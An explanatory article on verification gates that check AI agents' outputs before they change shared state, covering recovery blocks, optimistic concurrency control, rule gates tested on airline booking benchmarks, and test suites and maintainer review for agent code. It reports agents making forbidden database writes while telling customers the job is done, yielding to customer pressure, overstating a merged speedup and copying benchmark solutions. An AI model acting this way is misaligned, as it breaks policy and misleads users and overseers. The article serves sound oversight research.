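# Verification gates for AI agents: checking outputs before they change shared state

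## What a verification gate does

A verification gate is a point in an AI agent system where a program, another model or a person tests each output before it takes effect, and only outputs that pass go through. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files, write to databases, run commands and send messages. Other agents, programs and people read and act on what it writes, so one wrong entry can spread before anyone notices it. Database designers and engineers of fault-tolerant computers worked out the main parts of the idea in the 1970s and early 1980s.

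*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives an example in which three agents, for design, fabrication and cost, share the record of one steel beam. The cost agent reads version 3 of the record, obtains a quote and drafts an order for steel. Meanwhile, the design agent lengthens the beam from 1 m to 1.2 m, which creates version 4. The order is in the right format and its price matches the quote, so a reviewer who saw only the order would find no error, but the quote was for the shorter beam. In Heng's design, the software around the agents tracks which version each agent last read, and it refuses the order at the last step because the cost agent has not read version 4.

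### The terms and the update rule

The shared state is the data that other agents, programs or people read and act on. In this example it is the beam record and the budget; in other systems it may be a code repository, a customer database or a common memory. The drafted order is a proposal, which is an agent's output or intended action before it has changed the shared state. The verify operator is a function that takes the current state and a proposal and returns a verdict, in the simplest case accept or reject. The acceptance predicate is the condition a proposal must meet to be accepted. For the steel order it might be "the price matches the quote, and the quote refers to the current version of the beam". Commit is the step that makes a change durable or visible to others.

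Write s for the current state, o for the proposal, V for the verify operator and apply(s, o) for the state that would result from carrying the proposal out. The rule is then:

```
next state = apply(s, o)   if V(s, o) = accept
next state = s             otherwise
```

V takes both the proposal and the state as inputs. Heng defines the valid actions separately for each state, so the same order can be valid at version 3 and invalid at version 4. No check that examines only the order can catch the steel mistake.

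The rule also supports an argument by induction. Suppose a property holds at the start, such as total spending being within budget, and V accepts a proposal only if the property would still hold afterwards. Then the property holds after every commit, no matter how many agents there are or how bad their proposals are. The argument holds only if every write passes through the gate, the predicate captures the property people care about, and the state does not change between the check and the write. Designers ensure the last condition with an atomic check, which runs inside the same transaction as the write.

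The gate normally sits outside the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that supplies the model with information, executes its actions, stores state, and verifies results or recovers from failures. The survey divides the harness into six components, one of which is verification and governance. Heng also separates the model from the harness, which accepts, repairs or rejects each proposed tool call. Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978) gave the reason for this kind of separation in a survey of computer reliability. They argued that a check should ideally be independent of the system it examines, because otherwise a single fault can affect both and the error goes undetected.

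### Kinds of check

Gates differ mostly in what they put inside V.

| Kind of check | What it can decide | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Format and type | Whether the required fields are present and well formed | Whether the values are true or fit the current state |
| Rules over current state | Whether a change respects written rules, given the balances, permissions and versions on record | Anything that no rule covers, or that the record lacks |
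| Executed tests | Whether code gives the expected results on the cases run | How it behaves on cases nobody ran |
| Proof checking | Whether a formal proof establishes the stated claim | Whether the stated claim is the one people wanted |
| Model judgement | Matters that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a summary fits its source, but only with some error rate | Anything with certainty; it may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the proposal |
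| Human approval | Intent, exceptions, and facts that exist only outside the system | Large volumes at speed, or details the person has no time or evidence to examine |

Format checks, state rules and proof checkers are deterministic checks, which use program logic and give the same verdict on the same input. Tests are usually deterministic too, unless they depend on timing or an outside service. A model verifier is a language model asked to judge a proposal, and its verdict on the same proposal can change between runs.

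Even a perfect deterministic check is limited to the information the program holds. Randell and colleagues illustrated this with a stock control program. If someone makes a valid but false entry, the program cannot discover that the shelves hold less stock than its records show. Randell and colleagues concluded that practical checks enforce acceptability, their term for a standard lower than correctness.

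The strength of a check depends on what its designer takes for granted. *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, sets out the assumptions behind three methods. Testing assumes that the test cases are sufficient and that someone will recognise an error when it appears. Melliar-Smith thought both assumptions weak, because in many system failures a test had already triggered the fault and nobody recognised the result as wrong. Proof assumes correct descriptions of the environment, the programming language and the computer. Checks made while the program runs assume that they fail independently of the routine they check. All three methods also assume a correct specification, and combining them doesn't protect against a mistake in it, because the mistake passes into the program and every check built from it. For the other assumptions, he recommended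 using all three methods together so that no single false assumption defeats them all.

### Four verdicts, and a gate that breaks

Accept and reject are enough for the update rule, but working systems usually need two more verdicts. A gate can return a proposal for repair with the reason it was refused, and the agent then submits a revised version as a new proposal. This would suit the steel order, since the cost agent only has to obtain a new quote. The gate can also defer, which means it withholds the commit and passes the decision to a person or a stronger check. Deferral fits cases where the evidence is not readily available or the action exceeds the agent's authority. Every verdict except accept leaves the shared state unchanged, so a deferred proposal that nobody answers is in practice rejected.

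A gate can also fail because the test program crashes, the model verifier times out, or a record it needs is missing. A fail-closed gate then blocks the proposal, and a fail-open gate lets it through. The older designs were fail-closed. In Melliar-Smith's account, a crashed test counts as a failure of the surrounding program block, so work does not proceed on an unfinished check. Heng applies the same principle to missing information. If no available field would supply what a decision needs, the monitoring procedure always raises an alert instead of a pass. Fail-open gates are useful where a bad write is easy to reverse and stopping the system would be very disruptive. They are a poor choice for payments or deletions, and a designer can create one by accident, for instance by writing code that treats an empty list of objections as approval when the verifier never ran.

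### The arithmetic of a gate

A gate makes two kinds of mistake. A false approval accepts a proposal that should have been rejected, and a false rejection rejects one that should have been accepted. Let p be the share of proposals that are wrong, a the share of wrong proposals that the gate approves, and b the share of right proposals that it rejects. The share of commits that are wrong is then

```
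pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − b))
```

If p = 0.2, 200 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. With a = 0.1, the gate passes 20 of those. With b = 0.05, it blocks 40 of the 800 right ones and passes the other 760. So 20 of the 780 commits are wrong, or about 2.6%, compared with 20% without the gate. The gate blocks 220 proposals in total (22%), including the 40 right ones.

The odds of wrong to right among commits equal the odds among proposals multiplied by a / (1 − b), which is about 0.105 here. Halving the false-approval rate a halves that factor, while eliminating false rejections only lowers it from 0.105 to 0.1. The quality of the shared state therefore depends much more on a than on the false-rejection rate b, which mainly affects how much good work the gate holds up.

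The agent's quality matters as much as the gate's. With the same gate, 9.5% of commits are wrong if the agent is wrong half the time, and 0.2% if it is wrong 2% of the time. But with the better agent, most of the gate's rejections are mistaken. It blocks 67 of every 1,000 proposals, and 49 of those are correct. People who learn this may start to override the gate, which raises its real false-approval rate.

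Repair loops can raise the share of commits that are wrong, an effect the formula leaves out. Suppose the agent resubmits a rejected proposal up to twice without fixing the fault, and the verifier's errors are independent from one attempt to the next. A wrong proposal then gets through with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and the wrong share of commits rises from 2.6% to about 6.3%. These figures don't apply if the agent fixes its mistakes between attempts, so a designer has to find out whether it does before allowing many retries. Failing open also raises the wrong share. If the gate is down for 5% of proposals and lets all of those pass, the share rises from 2.6% to about 3.7%.

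If the two gates' errors were independent, adding a second gate behind the first would cut the share of accepted proposals that are wrong to roughly 0.3%, but together the gates would block about 28% of all proposals. If the second gate misses exactly the proposals that the first one misses, it catches no additional errors. Real pairs of checks presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, so the overlap in their errors should be measured.

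However, b is easier to estimate than a. A checker that reports nonexistent errors draws attention to itself, as Randell and colleagues observed, and its owners soon repair it, but one that misses real errors produces no signal. Complaints can therefore be used to estimate b, whereas estimating a requires someone to review accepted proposals and determine by other means whether they were correct.

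### Recovery blocks: test the result, restore the state, try another way

Enforcing the rule that a failed proposal leaves the state unchanged takes some machinery. One way is to let the work happen and undo it if it fails. A group around Brian Randell at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne developed this into the recovery block. *A program structure for error detection and recovery* (Horning, Lauer and colleagues, 1974) described a way to structure programs for this purpose and a mechanism that automatically saves the information needed for a restart. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) credits a 1975 paper with introducing the recovery block. That paper, reprinted as *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), addresses errors left over from faulty design, whereas earlier work had dealt mainly with occasional hardware malfunctions.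 A faulty design can produce results that are plausible but wrong, which is also the usual problem with agents.

In Melliar-Smith's notation a recovery block has this form:

```
ensure   <acceptance test>
by       <primary routine>
else by  <alternate routine>
else error
```

The program runs the primary routine and then evaluates the acceptance test, a true-or-false expression with no side effects. If the test passes, the program moves on. If the test fails, or if the primary routine crashes or exceeds its time limit, the system restores every variable outside the block to its value before the block began and runs an alternate, a different routine for the same job. The program then applies the same test to the alternate. If the last alternate fails, the block fails and recovery starts again in the enclosing block.

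Copying the entire memory at the start of each block would be far too slow. The inventors' patent, *Computer systems* (Randell, Kerr and colleagues, 1979), describes a separate store that receives a variable's old value only when the block first changes it. In the patent's example, the primary routine changes a variable N from 1 to 3. When the test fails, the machine writes 1 back, and the alternate starts as if the primary routine had never run. The alternate receives no information about what went wrong, since all evidence of the failure goes to a log for later study. A repair verdict, by contrast, gives the agent the reason for the refusal, which is the useful part.

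Melliar-Smith's example of an acceptance test is for a block that sorts a list of numbers. The test checks that the result is in order and that its sum equals the sum of the original list. It does not check that the result contains the same numbers. To keep the test fast, the designer accepted that this would let some wrong results pass. For example, if the original list is 5, 1, 3, a faulty routine that returned 2, 3, 4 would pass.

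Fallbacks can weaken a test further. Another of his examples has to append an item to a sequence, and its last resort is to issue a warning, discard the sequence and continue with an empty one. The shared test therefore requires only that the sequence be consistent, so an empty sequence passes. Shrivastava and Akinpelu, in *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks*, concluded that, in general, a common test can be no stronger than the weakest acceptable alternative allows. They proposed putting a second, stricter test inside the primary routine.

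How much reliability does all this buy? Melliar-Smith built a small probability model for blocks nested inside one another. Let f be the chance that a piece of code creates an error, g the chance that an acceptance test misses an error put to it (the false-approval rate again), and M the number of inner blocks inside each outer one. To a good approximation, the chance of an undetected error leaving a block is

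```
E(outer) ≈ g × (f + M × E(inner))
```

Each level multiplies the errors it inherits by gM. With g = 0.1, inherited errors halve at each level outward if there are five inner blocks and double if there are twenty. An agent's task with many subtasks, each with its own gate, has the same structure. The number of alternates doesn't affect the result as long as there are at least two, because alternates help only with errors that a test has caught.

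In the model, tests and routines fail independently, but Melliar-Smith did not believe this of well-tested software. Thorough validation removes the random coding mistakes, so a high proportion of the remaining errors are design errors. Recovery blocks give no protection against these, because they affect the routines and the test alike. He concluded that recovery blocks could not by themselves meet the reliability requirements of flight control. He did see a narrower use, suggested by NASA staff, in which engineers try improved but less trusted versions as the primary routine while keeping an old, fully validated routine as the alternate and a fully validated test. Someone who wants to put a capable but unreliable agent in front of an established procedure is in a similar position.

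### Optimistic concurrency control: work on copies, check, then write

The other way to leave the state unchanged is not to touch it until the check has passed. In *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, Kung and Robinson (1981) developed this approach for databases with many simultaneous users. The standard protection was locking, where a process blocks others from a piece of data while it works. Kung and Robinson pointed out that a lock may be necessary only in the worst case. If two processes each pick one of n records at random, they collide about once in n transactions, but with locking they must lock the record every time.

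Their transactions have three phases instead. In the read phase, a transaction can read anything in the database but makes all its changes on private copies. In the validation phase, the system checks whether other transactions have interfered. If none have, the write phase makes the copies public. Otherwise, the system discards the copies and restarts the transaction.

The system numbers transactions as they commit and records each one's write set, the items it changed. A new transaction notes the latest number when it begins and records the items it reads as its read set. Before it commits, the system compares this read set with the write sets of all transactions that committed after it began, and the check fails if any item appears in both. In the simplest version, the comparison and the write phase share one critical section, a stretch of program that only one process can execute at a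 time, so no other transaction can commit between them. The outcome is then the same as if the transactions had run one after another in some order.

In the steel order example, the cost agent's read set and the write set of the design agent's commit both contain the beam record. Validation therefore fails, and the cost agent starts again from a beam of 1.2 m.

The system can keep only a limited number of old write sets, so a very slow transaction may need one that has been discarded. Validation then fails, which makes this a fail-closed gate. A transaction may also fail repeatedly because others keep finishing first. Kung and Robinson handled this by letting it run once more without releasing the critical section, which amounts to locking the whole database until it finishes.

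They had reason to expect both cases to be rare. For two simultaneous insertions into a three-level index with 10,000 pages at its lowest level, they calculated a conflict probability below 0.0007. Conflicts may be more common among agents, because a language model can spend minutes between reading a record and proposing a change. The longer that gap, the more changes others commit in the meantime. Locking everything for a transaction that keeps failing would make every other agent wait for one model to finish.

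Kung and Robinson's validation tests only for interference between transactions, because they assume that each transaction, run alone, keeps the data sound. An order based on the current beam would pass even if it had a misplaced decimal point. A recovery block's acceptance test could catch that error, but the recovery block was designed for a process working in isolation. Randell and Xu recall that when processes interact, one error could set off what the Newcastle group named the domino effect, in which uncoordinated recovery leaves none of the processes able to recover. A gate for agents that share state needs an acceptance predicate that checks both the proposal's content and whether the data the agent read is still current.

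## Rule checks before a database write: the airline booking experiments

The simplest gates apply written rules to one database write at a time. Several research groups have tested them on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a customer played by a second language model. The agent books, changes and cancels flights through software tools, and its prompt contains the airline's policy. The policy requires the agent to list the details of a booking change, get an explicit yes from the customer, and deny requests that break the rules (*τ²-Bench*, 2025). When the conversation ends, the benchmark checks whether the database is in the right state.

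### Forbidden writes that raise no error

The airline tools do not enforce this policy. The cancellation tool can check that a reservation exists and then cancel it, even if the policy forbids this because of the fare or booking date. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints the rules for an earlier version of the benchmark, including a warning to the agent that the booking interface will not check eligibility.

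Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied what happens when the agent overlooks a rule. The tool runs the forbidden call and reports success, the agent may tell the customer that everything is done, and nothing in the transcript reveals the mistake. They call this a silent wrong-state failure: the final database is wrong, but no tool returned an error. With gpt-4o-mini, a low-cost OpenAI model, 78% of the failures they observed were silent. Some of these may not be policy violations, since booking the wrong flight or forgetting a change would also leave the database wrong without causing an error.

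Rerunning the agent is a poor remedy, because an operator who runs each request once gets no signal that a retry is needed. The model succeeded in 29.6% of runs but in all five attempts on only 8.0% of tasks, so its compliance varied from run to run.

### The gate and its four rules

Reddy and colleagues put a deterministic check between the agent and each tool that writes to the database:

```
g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject
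```

Here, the verify operator's proposal is a single tool call. Each gate is a short Python function that reads the same records the agent can read. It makes no model calls, writes nothing, and has no access to the benchmark's answers. The gates run in a fixed order. At the first rejection, the software skips the tool call and gives the agent the reason in place of the tool's result. The agent can then submit a different call, so a rejection also works as a request for repair.

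| Gate | Write it checks | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | Cancelling a reservation | Cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flown-flight rules forbid |
| Baggage allowance | Changing baggage | Wrong charges for free bags, and removal of bags against policy |
| Passenger count | Changing passengers | Any change in the number of passengers |
| Read before write | Any write to a record | Writes to a record the agent has not read in this session |

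The read-before-write rule needs a log of the session as well as the database. The rule checks that the agent has read a record, but not whether the record has changed since. Kung and Robinson's validation phase tests for such changes.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) expresses the cancellation policy as explicit rules. In outline:

```
reject  if any flight in the reservation has been flown
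allow   if the customer booked within the last 24 hours
        or the airline cancelled the flight
        or the cabin is business class
        or insurance covers the reason (health or weather)
reject  otherwise
```

A program can look up all of these facts except the reason for cancelling, which the agent has to get from the customer. An insured customer who falsely claims to be ill would therefore pass a gate that reads only the database.

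Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, ran a similar gate on the same benchmark and described how it handled one cancellation request. The customer in task 38 asks to cancel a reservation that meets none of the four conditions, and confirms when the agent asks. The agent calls the cancellation tool. The gate blocks the call, leaving the reservation unchanged, and returns an error that names the rule and lists what it requires, which is a booking less than 24 hours old, a flight cancelled by the airline, business class, or insurance. The agent then explains to the customer why each condition does not apply. The run passes the benchmark's checks on both the database and what the agent told the customer. Asking for confirmation could not have prevented this error, because the customer wanted to cancel.

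Reddy and colleagues examined task 48, in which the customer gives false information to try to get a forbidden cancellation. Gated agents based on gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1 solved it in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without the gate solved it at most once in 16. The false information didn't affect the gate because it took the facts from the database. But agents don't always recover well after a block. In task 39, the gate repeatedly blocked gpt-4o-mini, which never found a permitted plan and failed all five runs.

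### How much the gates improved task success

Reddy and colleagues ran all 50 airline tasks five times with the gates and five times without, using the same software for both. They used a corrected set of tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original tasks, including wrong answer keys. The benchmark scores a run by replaying the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the environment without the gate, so a cancellation that the gate had blocked could go through during the replay. To prevent this, they removed blocked calls from the record before scoring.

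| Agent and tasks | Without gates | With gates | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 5 runs per task | 29.6% | 42.0% | +12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| The 26 tasks where a gate fired | 13.8% | 33.1% | +19.2 (6.9 to 33.1) |
| The 24 tasks where no gate fired | 46.7% | 51.7% | +5.0 (−5.0 to 14.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini replication, 15 runs per task | 30.8% | 43.1% | +12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
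| gpt-5.2, 5 runs per task | 61.2% | 71.6% | +10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The replication used new random seeds, so luck in the original runs is unlikely to explain the gain. But it reused the same 50 tasks, and tripling the number of runs did not narrow the interval, presumably because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. It also did not test whether the rules fit these tasks unusually well. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy and evaluated them on one task set, and they acknowledge that freezing the gates and testing them on unseen tasks would be a cleaner test.

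With the gates, gpt-4o-mini succeeded in 31 more runs out of 250, and 25 of those were on the 26 tasks where a gate had rejected something, which supports the paper's explanation of the gain. The other six were on tasks with no rejections, so rejections cannot explain them, and an increase of that size is within chance variation. Counting only the 25 gives a gain of 10 points. If the 26 tasks also had a chance increase of 5 points, the gates contributed about 7 points overall. Consistency improved more than average success, with the share of tasks solved in all five runs rising from 8.0% to 26.0%.

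The gpt-5.2 result is weaker evidence, because Reddy and colleagues did not replicate it and its interval almost reaches zero. The gates fired in 43 of the 250 gpt-5.2 runs, so a much stronger model still attempted forbidden writes. With the gates, success doubled from 33.3% to 66.7% on the 18 tasks where they fired, although the agent did worse on three of those 18. Success fell by 2.5 points on the remaining tasks. OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini in July 2024 and gpt-5.2 in December 2025, so neither result shows how often the newest models attempt such writes.

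### Auditing each rule separately

A gate that always gives the same verdict can still be wrong every time, so Reddy and colleagues checked how often each rule was right by comparing the calls it blocked with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a rejection as false if the reference solution performs that write, and as correct otherwise. Precision is the share of rejections that are correct. They also audited a fifth rule, on basic economy fares, that they had tried but left out of the main set.

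| Rule | Rejections | Correct | False | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 points |

The baggage rule blocked 40 legitimate changes to stop two bad ones, so no airline would want to keep it in that form. The read-before-write rule's false rejections may do less harm, because the agent can usually read the record and try again.

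Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation rule accounts for almost all of the improvement. It made half of the rejections in the audit, none of them false, and it is the only rule whose removal lowered success. But that drop was only 2 points, while the whole set of rules raised success by 12. Removing the passenger rule raised success by 4 points even though that rule never blocked a legitimate write, so changes of this size may be mostly noise. The audit is a good reason to keep the cancellation rule and repair the baggage rule, but it doesn't show how much of the gain each rule produced.

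Precision also doesn't count the forbidden writes that a rule let through. A rule that blocked only one forbidden cancellation and missed a hundred would have 100% precision.

### An independent airline test

Zhang and colleagues tested a gate with rules that a model had written. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, turned the airline policy into 16 rules in one call. The rules covered six tools that write to the database, and they gave the expected verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written test cases. The same model then played both agent and customer on the 50 tasks, with two runs per task.

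With the gate, task success rose from 39% to 54%, a gain of 15 points with an interval from 4 to 26. The share of runs with a wrongful write, one that is not in the task's reference solution, fell from 54% to 35%. The agent carried out 26 writes that broke one of the rules when it ran without the gate, and it carried out none with the gate. The gate refused 33 calls, 14 of which were ineligible cancellations.

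A third of the runs still contained a wrongful write because many mistakes break no rule. Runs whose only fault was an extra write fell from 35 to 14 out of 100, but runs where the agent used the right tool with wrong details, such as the wrong flight or payment method, went from 19 to 21. Checking whether a permitted flight is the one the customer asked for requires the conversation as well as the database.

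To test for false rejections, Zhang and colleagues replayed the 49 writes in the reference solutions, and the gate blocked none of them. They had already adjusted two rules after comparing them with reference solutions, though the adjustment made no difference on these 49 writes. But when they had the model generate a new set of rules from the same policy, using the vocabulary from before the adjustment, the new set blocked 10 of the 49. Each new set of rules generated this way therefore needs to be tested before use.

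With Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller but more successful agent, the same gate made no clear difference. Success rose from 73.0% to 75.5%, but the interval for the change includes zero, and the share of runs with a wrongful write fell from 28.5% to 26.0%. Without the gate, the smaller agent broke a rule in only 3.5% of its runs, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B, so the gate had little to correct. In this test, the rate of attempted violations was therefore a much better guide to a gate's value than model size. A team can measure that rate in advance by running the rules on old transcripts.

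Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agent needed to be blocked or only better informed. In one version, the software showed the agent which rules applied to the records it read, but let every write through. Success was 52%, and four forbidden writes went through. Another version refused a forbidden call once, with the reason, and let it through if the agent repeated it. Success was 49%, and eight forbidden writes went through, typically after the simulated customer pressured the agent. Only the version that always refused forbidden calls let none through. The intervals for the three versions' success rates overlap, so most of the gain in task success may come from telling the agent about the rule at the right moment.

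### Successful runs that broke the policy

Task success can hide rule violations. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran another airline test, with Google's gemma-4-26B as the agent and rules that a model had extracted from the policy. Success rose from 39.2% without the gate to 47.6% with it, although the interval for this gain includes zero. They also checked all executed writes against a separate set of hand-written rules. Without the gate, 66.3% of writes broke a rule, and 17 of the agent's 98 successful runs contained at least one such write. With the gate, 2.6% of writes broke a rule, none of them in successful runs. The rate without the gate falls to 36.8% if the confirmation rule is read as letting a single yes from the customer cover several writes.

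The gate in this test had a fault that comparison with the hand-written rules could not reveal. The policy bars customers from modifying basic economy flights but lets them change cabin while keeping the same flights. The extracted rule blocked every use of the flight-change tool on a basic economy booking, including permitted cabin upgrades. The hand-written set contained the same mistake and reproduced all 228 of the gate's refusals in a replay. Agreement between two sets of rules is weak evidence that they are correct if both come from the same reading of the policy. Yu and colleagues found the error only after asking another model to review refusals and checking its objections against the transcripts.

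### Where rule gates add little, and what they leave open

In the retail part of τ²-bench, the tools already enforce many of the shop's rules, so a forbidden call returns an error and changes nothing. Reddy and colleagues tested a set of retail gates on eight tasks, and the number of successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from a coding error that made a gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted. When the tools already enforce the rules, they recommend skipping the gate or putting the rule in the tool itself. On the multi-turn tasks of BFCL, a benchmark for tool use, their gate never fired in 200 entries. Yu and colleagues also found no significant change in retail success, which was 52.4% without their gate and 50.2% with it.

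Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail-open, meaning that a write goes ahead if its check crashes, so that bugs in the gates would not block legitimate work. This limits the guarantee they claim for the blocked writes. For example, if a reservation lacked a field that the cancellation rule needs, the rule could crash, and the software would then cancel the reservation without a check.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, instead wrote their policies in Lean 4, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and used a gate that blocks a call if any fact it needs is missing or malformed. They tested it with five Qwen models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database without the gate and none with it. The gate did not improve task success, which was 72.7% without it and 70.9% with it, a difference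 that is not statistically significant. The 33 calls occurred in 28 of roughly 1,390 runs, or 2%, so blocking them could not have raised success by much.

That experiment also helps answer a question Reddy and colleagues left open, whether their agents recovered because of the block or because of the reason given with it. When Sankar and colleagues' gate returned only a message that a call had not run, task success was 68.9%, significantly lower than without a gate. When the message named the failed rule and included a hint, agents more often met the missing requirement and completed the action, in 48 cases compared with 34. Task success was 2 points higher than with the bare refusal, but the difference was not significant. Reasons appear to make refusals less disruptive, but most blocked actions still never went through, as expected given that many were forbidden outright.

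All of these gates check one call at a time, just before it runs. Unless the rule runs inside the write transaction, another agent could still change the reservation between the check and the write. A series of permitted writes can also leave a task half done. The retail policy allows one modification per order, so an agent that changes the items first can no longer correct the delivery address. Yu and colleagues observed this failure both with and without their gate. To detect that an address change was to follow the item change, a gate would have to hold back all of the task's writes and check them together.

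## Merging agents' code and proofs: tests, proof checkers and reviewers

Software teams already hold back all of a task's changes and check them together. Their shared state is the main branch of a code repository, the version that other developers build on. An agent edits its own branch, a separate copy of the code, and then opens a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to merge the branch into main. The pull request proposes the changes, and merging commits them to the shared state.

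### One pull request, from branch to main

Opening a pull request normally starts continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the changed software on a clean machine and runs the project's automated checks. These usually include tests and a linter, a program that enforces style rules. Maintainers can mark some checks as required, and the hosting site then prevents a merge until those checks pass. Other failures don't block a merge. When a check fails, the agent can read the log and push a fix to the same branch, which reruns the checks. A reviewer then reads the changes and approves them, asks for revisions or closes the pull request.

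*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the record of one pull request to the scheduling software Cal.com. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, replaced a nested loop with a faster lookup in a function that took about six seconds to find appointment slots across hundreds of date ranges. Devin also added a speed test and claimed in the pull request's description that the time had fallen to about 70 milliseconds. Three minutes after Devin opened the pull request, a maintainer suggested lowering the test's time limit from two seconds to one. A second maintainer approved the pull request, and the first merged it a little over an hour after it was opened.

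Nobody in the thread reported repeating the measurement. The speed test would not have confirmed the claim either, because even with the lower limit it would pass a version that took 0.9 seconds, more than ten times the claimed figure. The change was therefore merged under a weaker condition than the one in its description.

### What a passing test suite establishes

A test suite used as an acceptance predicate usually has two parts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes them for SWE-bench, a benchmark built from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. Let F be the tests that fail on the current code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and let R be the regression tests, which pass already and should continue to pass. Then:

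```
V(s, o) = accept   if every test in F and R passes on apply(s, o)
V(s, o) = reject   otherwise
```

A pass shows that the changed program gave the expected results on the tested inputs, in the environment where the tests ran. The tests in F show that the change did something the old code did not, and the tests in R show that it preserved the listed behaviour. A pass does not show how the program behaves on other inputs, whether the tests match what people asked for, whether the code is readable, or whether the maintainers want the feature. It also applies only to the version of main that the tests used, so two pull requests that pass separately can fail together.

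Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged performance fixes written by agents, all of which included a change to the tests. In 14 of them, the new code behaved differently from the old code on inputs that the tests did not cover. Some of those differences may be harmless, but a performance fix is supposed to change only the speed.

### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench shows that tests can also reject correct patches. A model attempting a problem receives the issue text and the repository, but not the tests that will grade its patch. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such faults by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

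In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. One pylint problem asks for type hints to appear in generated diagrams, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour runs.
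- In 18.8%, the tests covered additional features. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three, so a model can repair the bug it was given and still fail.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 if all the others are sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems are invalid, and noted that a looser standard would support the lower figure. Part of the gap may therefore come from different views of how much an engineer should have to infer from the repository.

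False rejections of this kind are less serious in a live project if the agent can see why its code failed. The pylint error names the missing function, so an agent that reads the log can rename its own function and try again. But an agent that keeps editing until the tests pass will also change correct code to fit a mistaken test.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and human engineers, reviewing them separately, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken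 and withdrew its recommendation.

Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to reject incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that wrongly passes a patch produces no such record.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes another way to pass without solving the task. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Copying makes the benchmark invalid as a test of ability, but it matters less for a merge gate because a copied fix can still be correct.

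### Passing patches that maintainers would not merge

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured false approvals by asking maintainers to review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches, of which 265 had passed and 31 had failed. The patches came from five models, the newest of which were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

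The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Human review is therefore a noisy standard. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time received an adjusted rate of 50%. This assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good agent patch as a good human one.

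After the correction, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Scores based on tests averaged 24 percentage points higher than scores based on maintainers' decisions, or 35 points higher without the correction. Maintainers said they rejected patches because they did not properly solve the issue, broke other code, or were too low in quality.

This result gives the share of approved patches that were wrong, which is different from the false-approval rate a. The five models attempted 95 issues each, or 475 in total. If half of the 265 passing patches and all 210 failing ones were unacceptable, the tests approved about 130 of roughly 340 unacceptable patches. This gives a rough estimate for a of nearly 40%, measured against everything a maintainer cares about. The rate for functional errors alone would be lower, because the tests were not meant to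 judge style.

The maintainers reviewed the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of those issues. This is consistent with OpenAI's audit, because a test that could reject a correct solution may not do so in a small sample.

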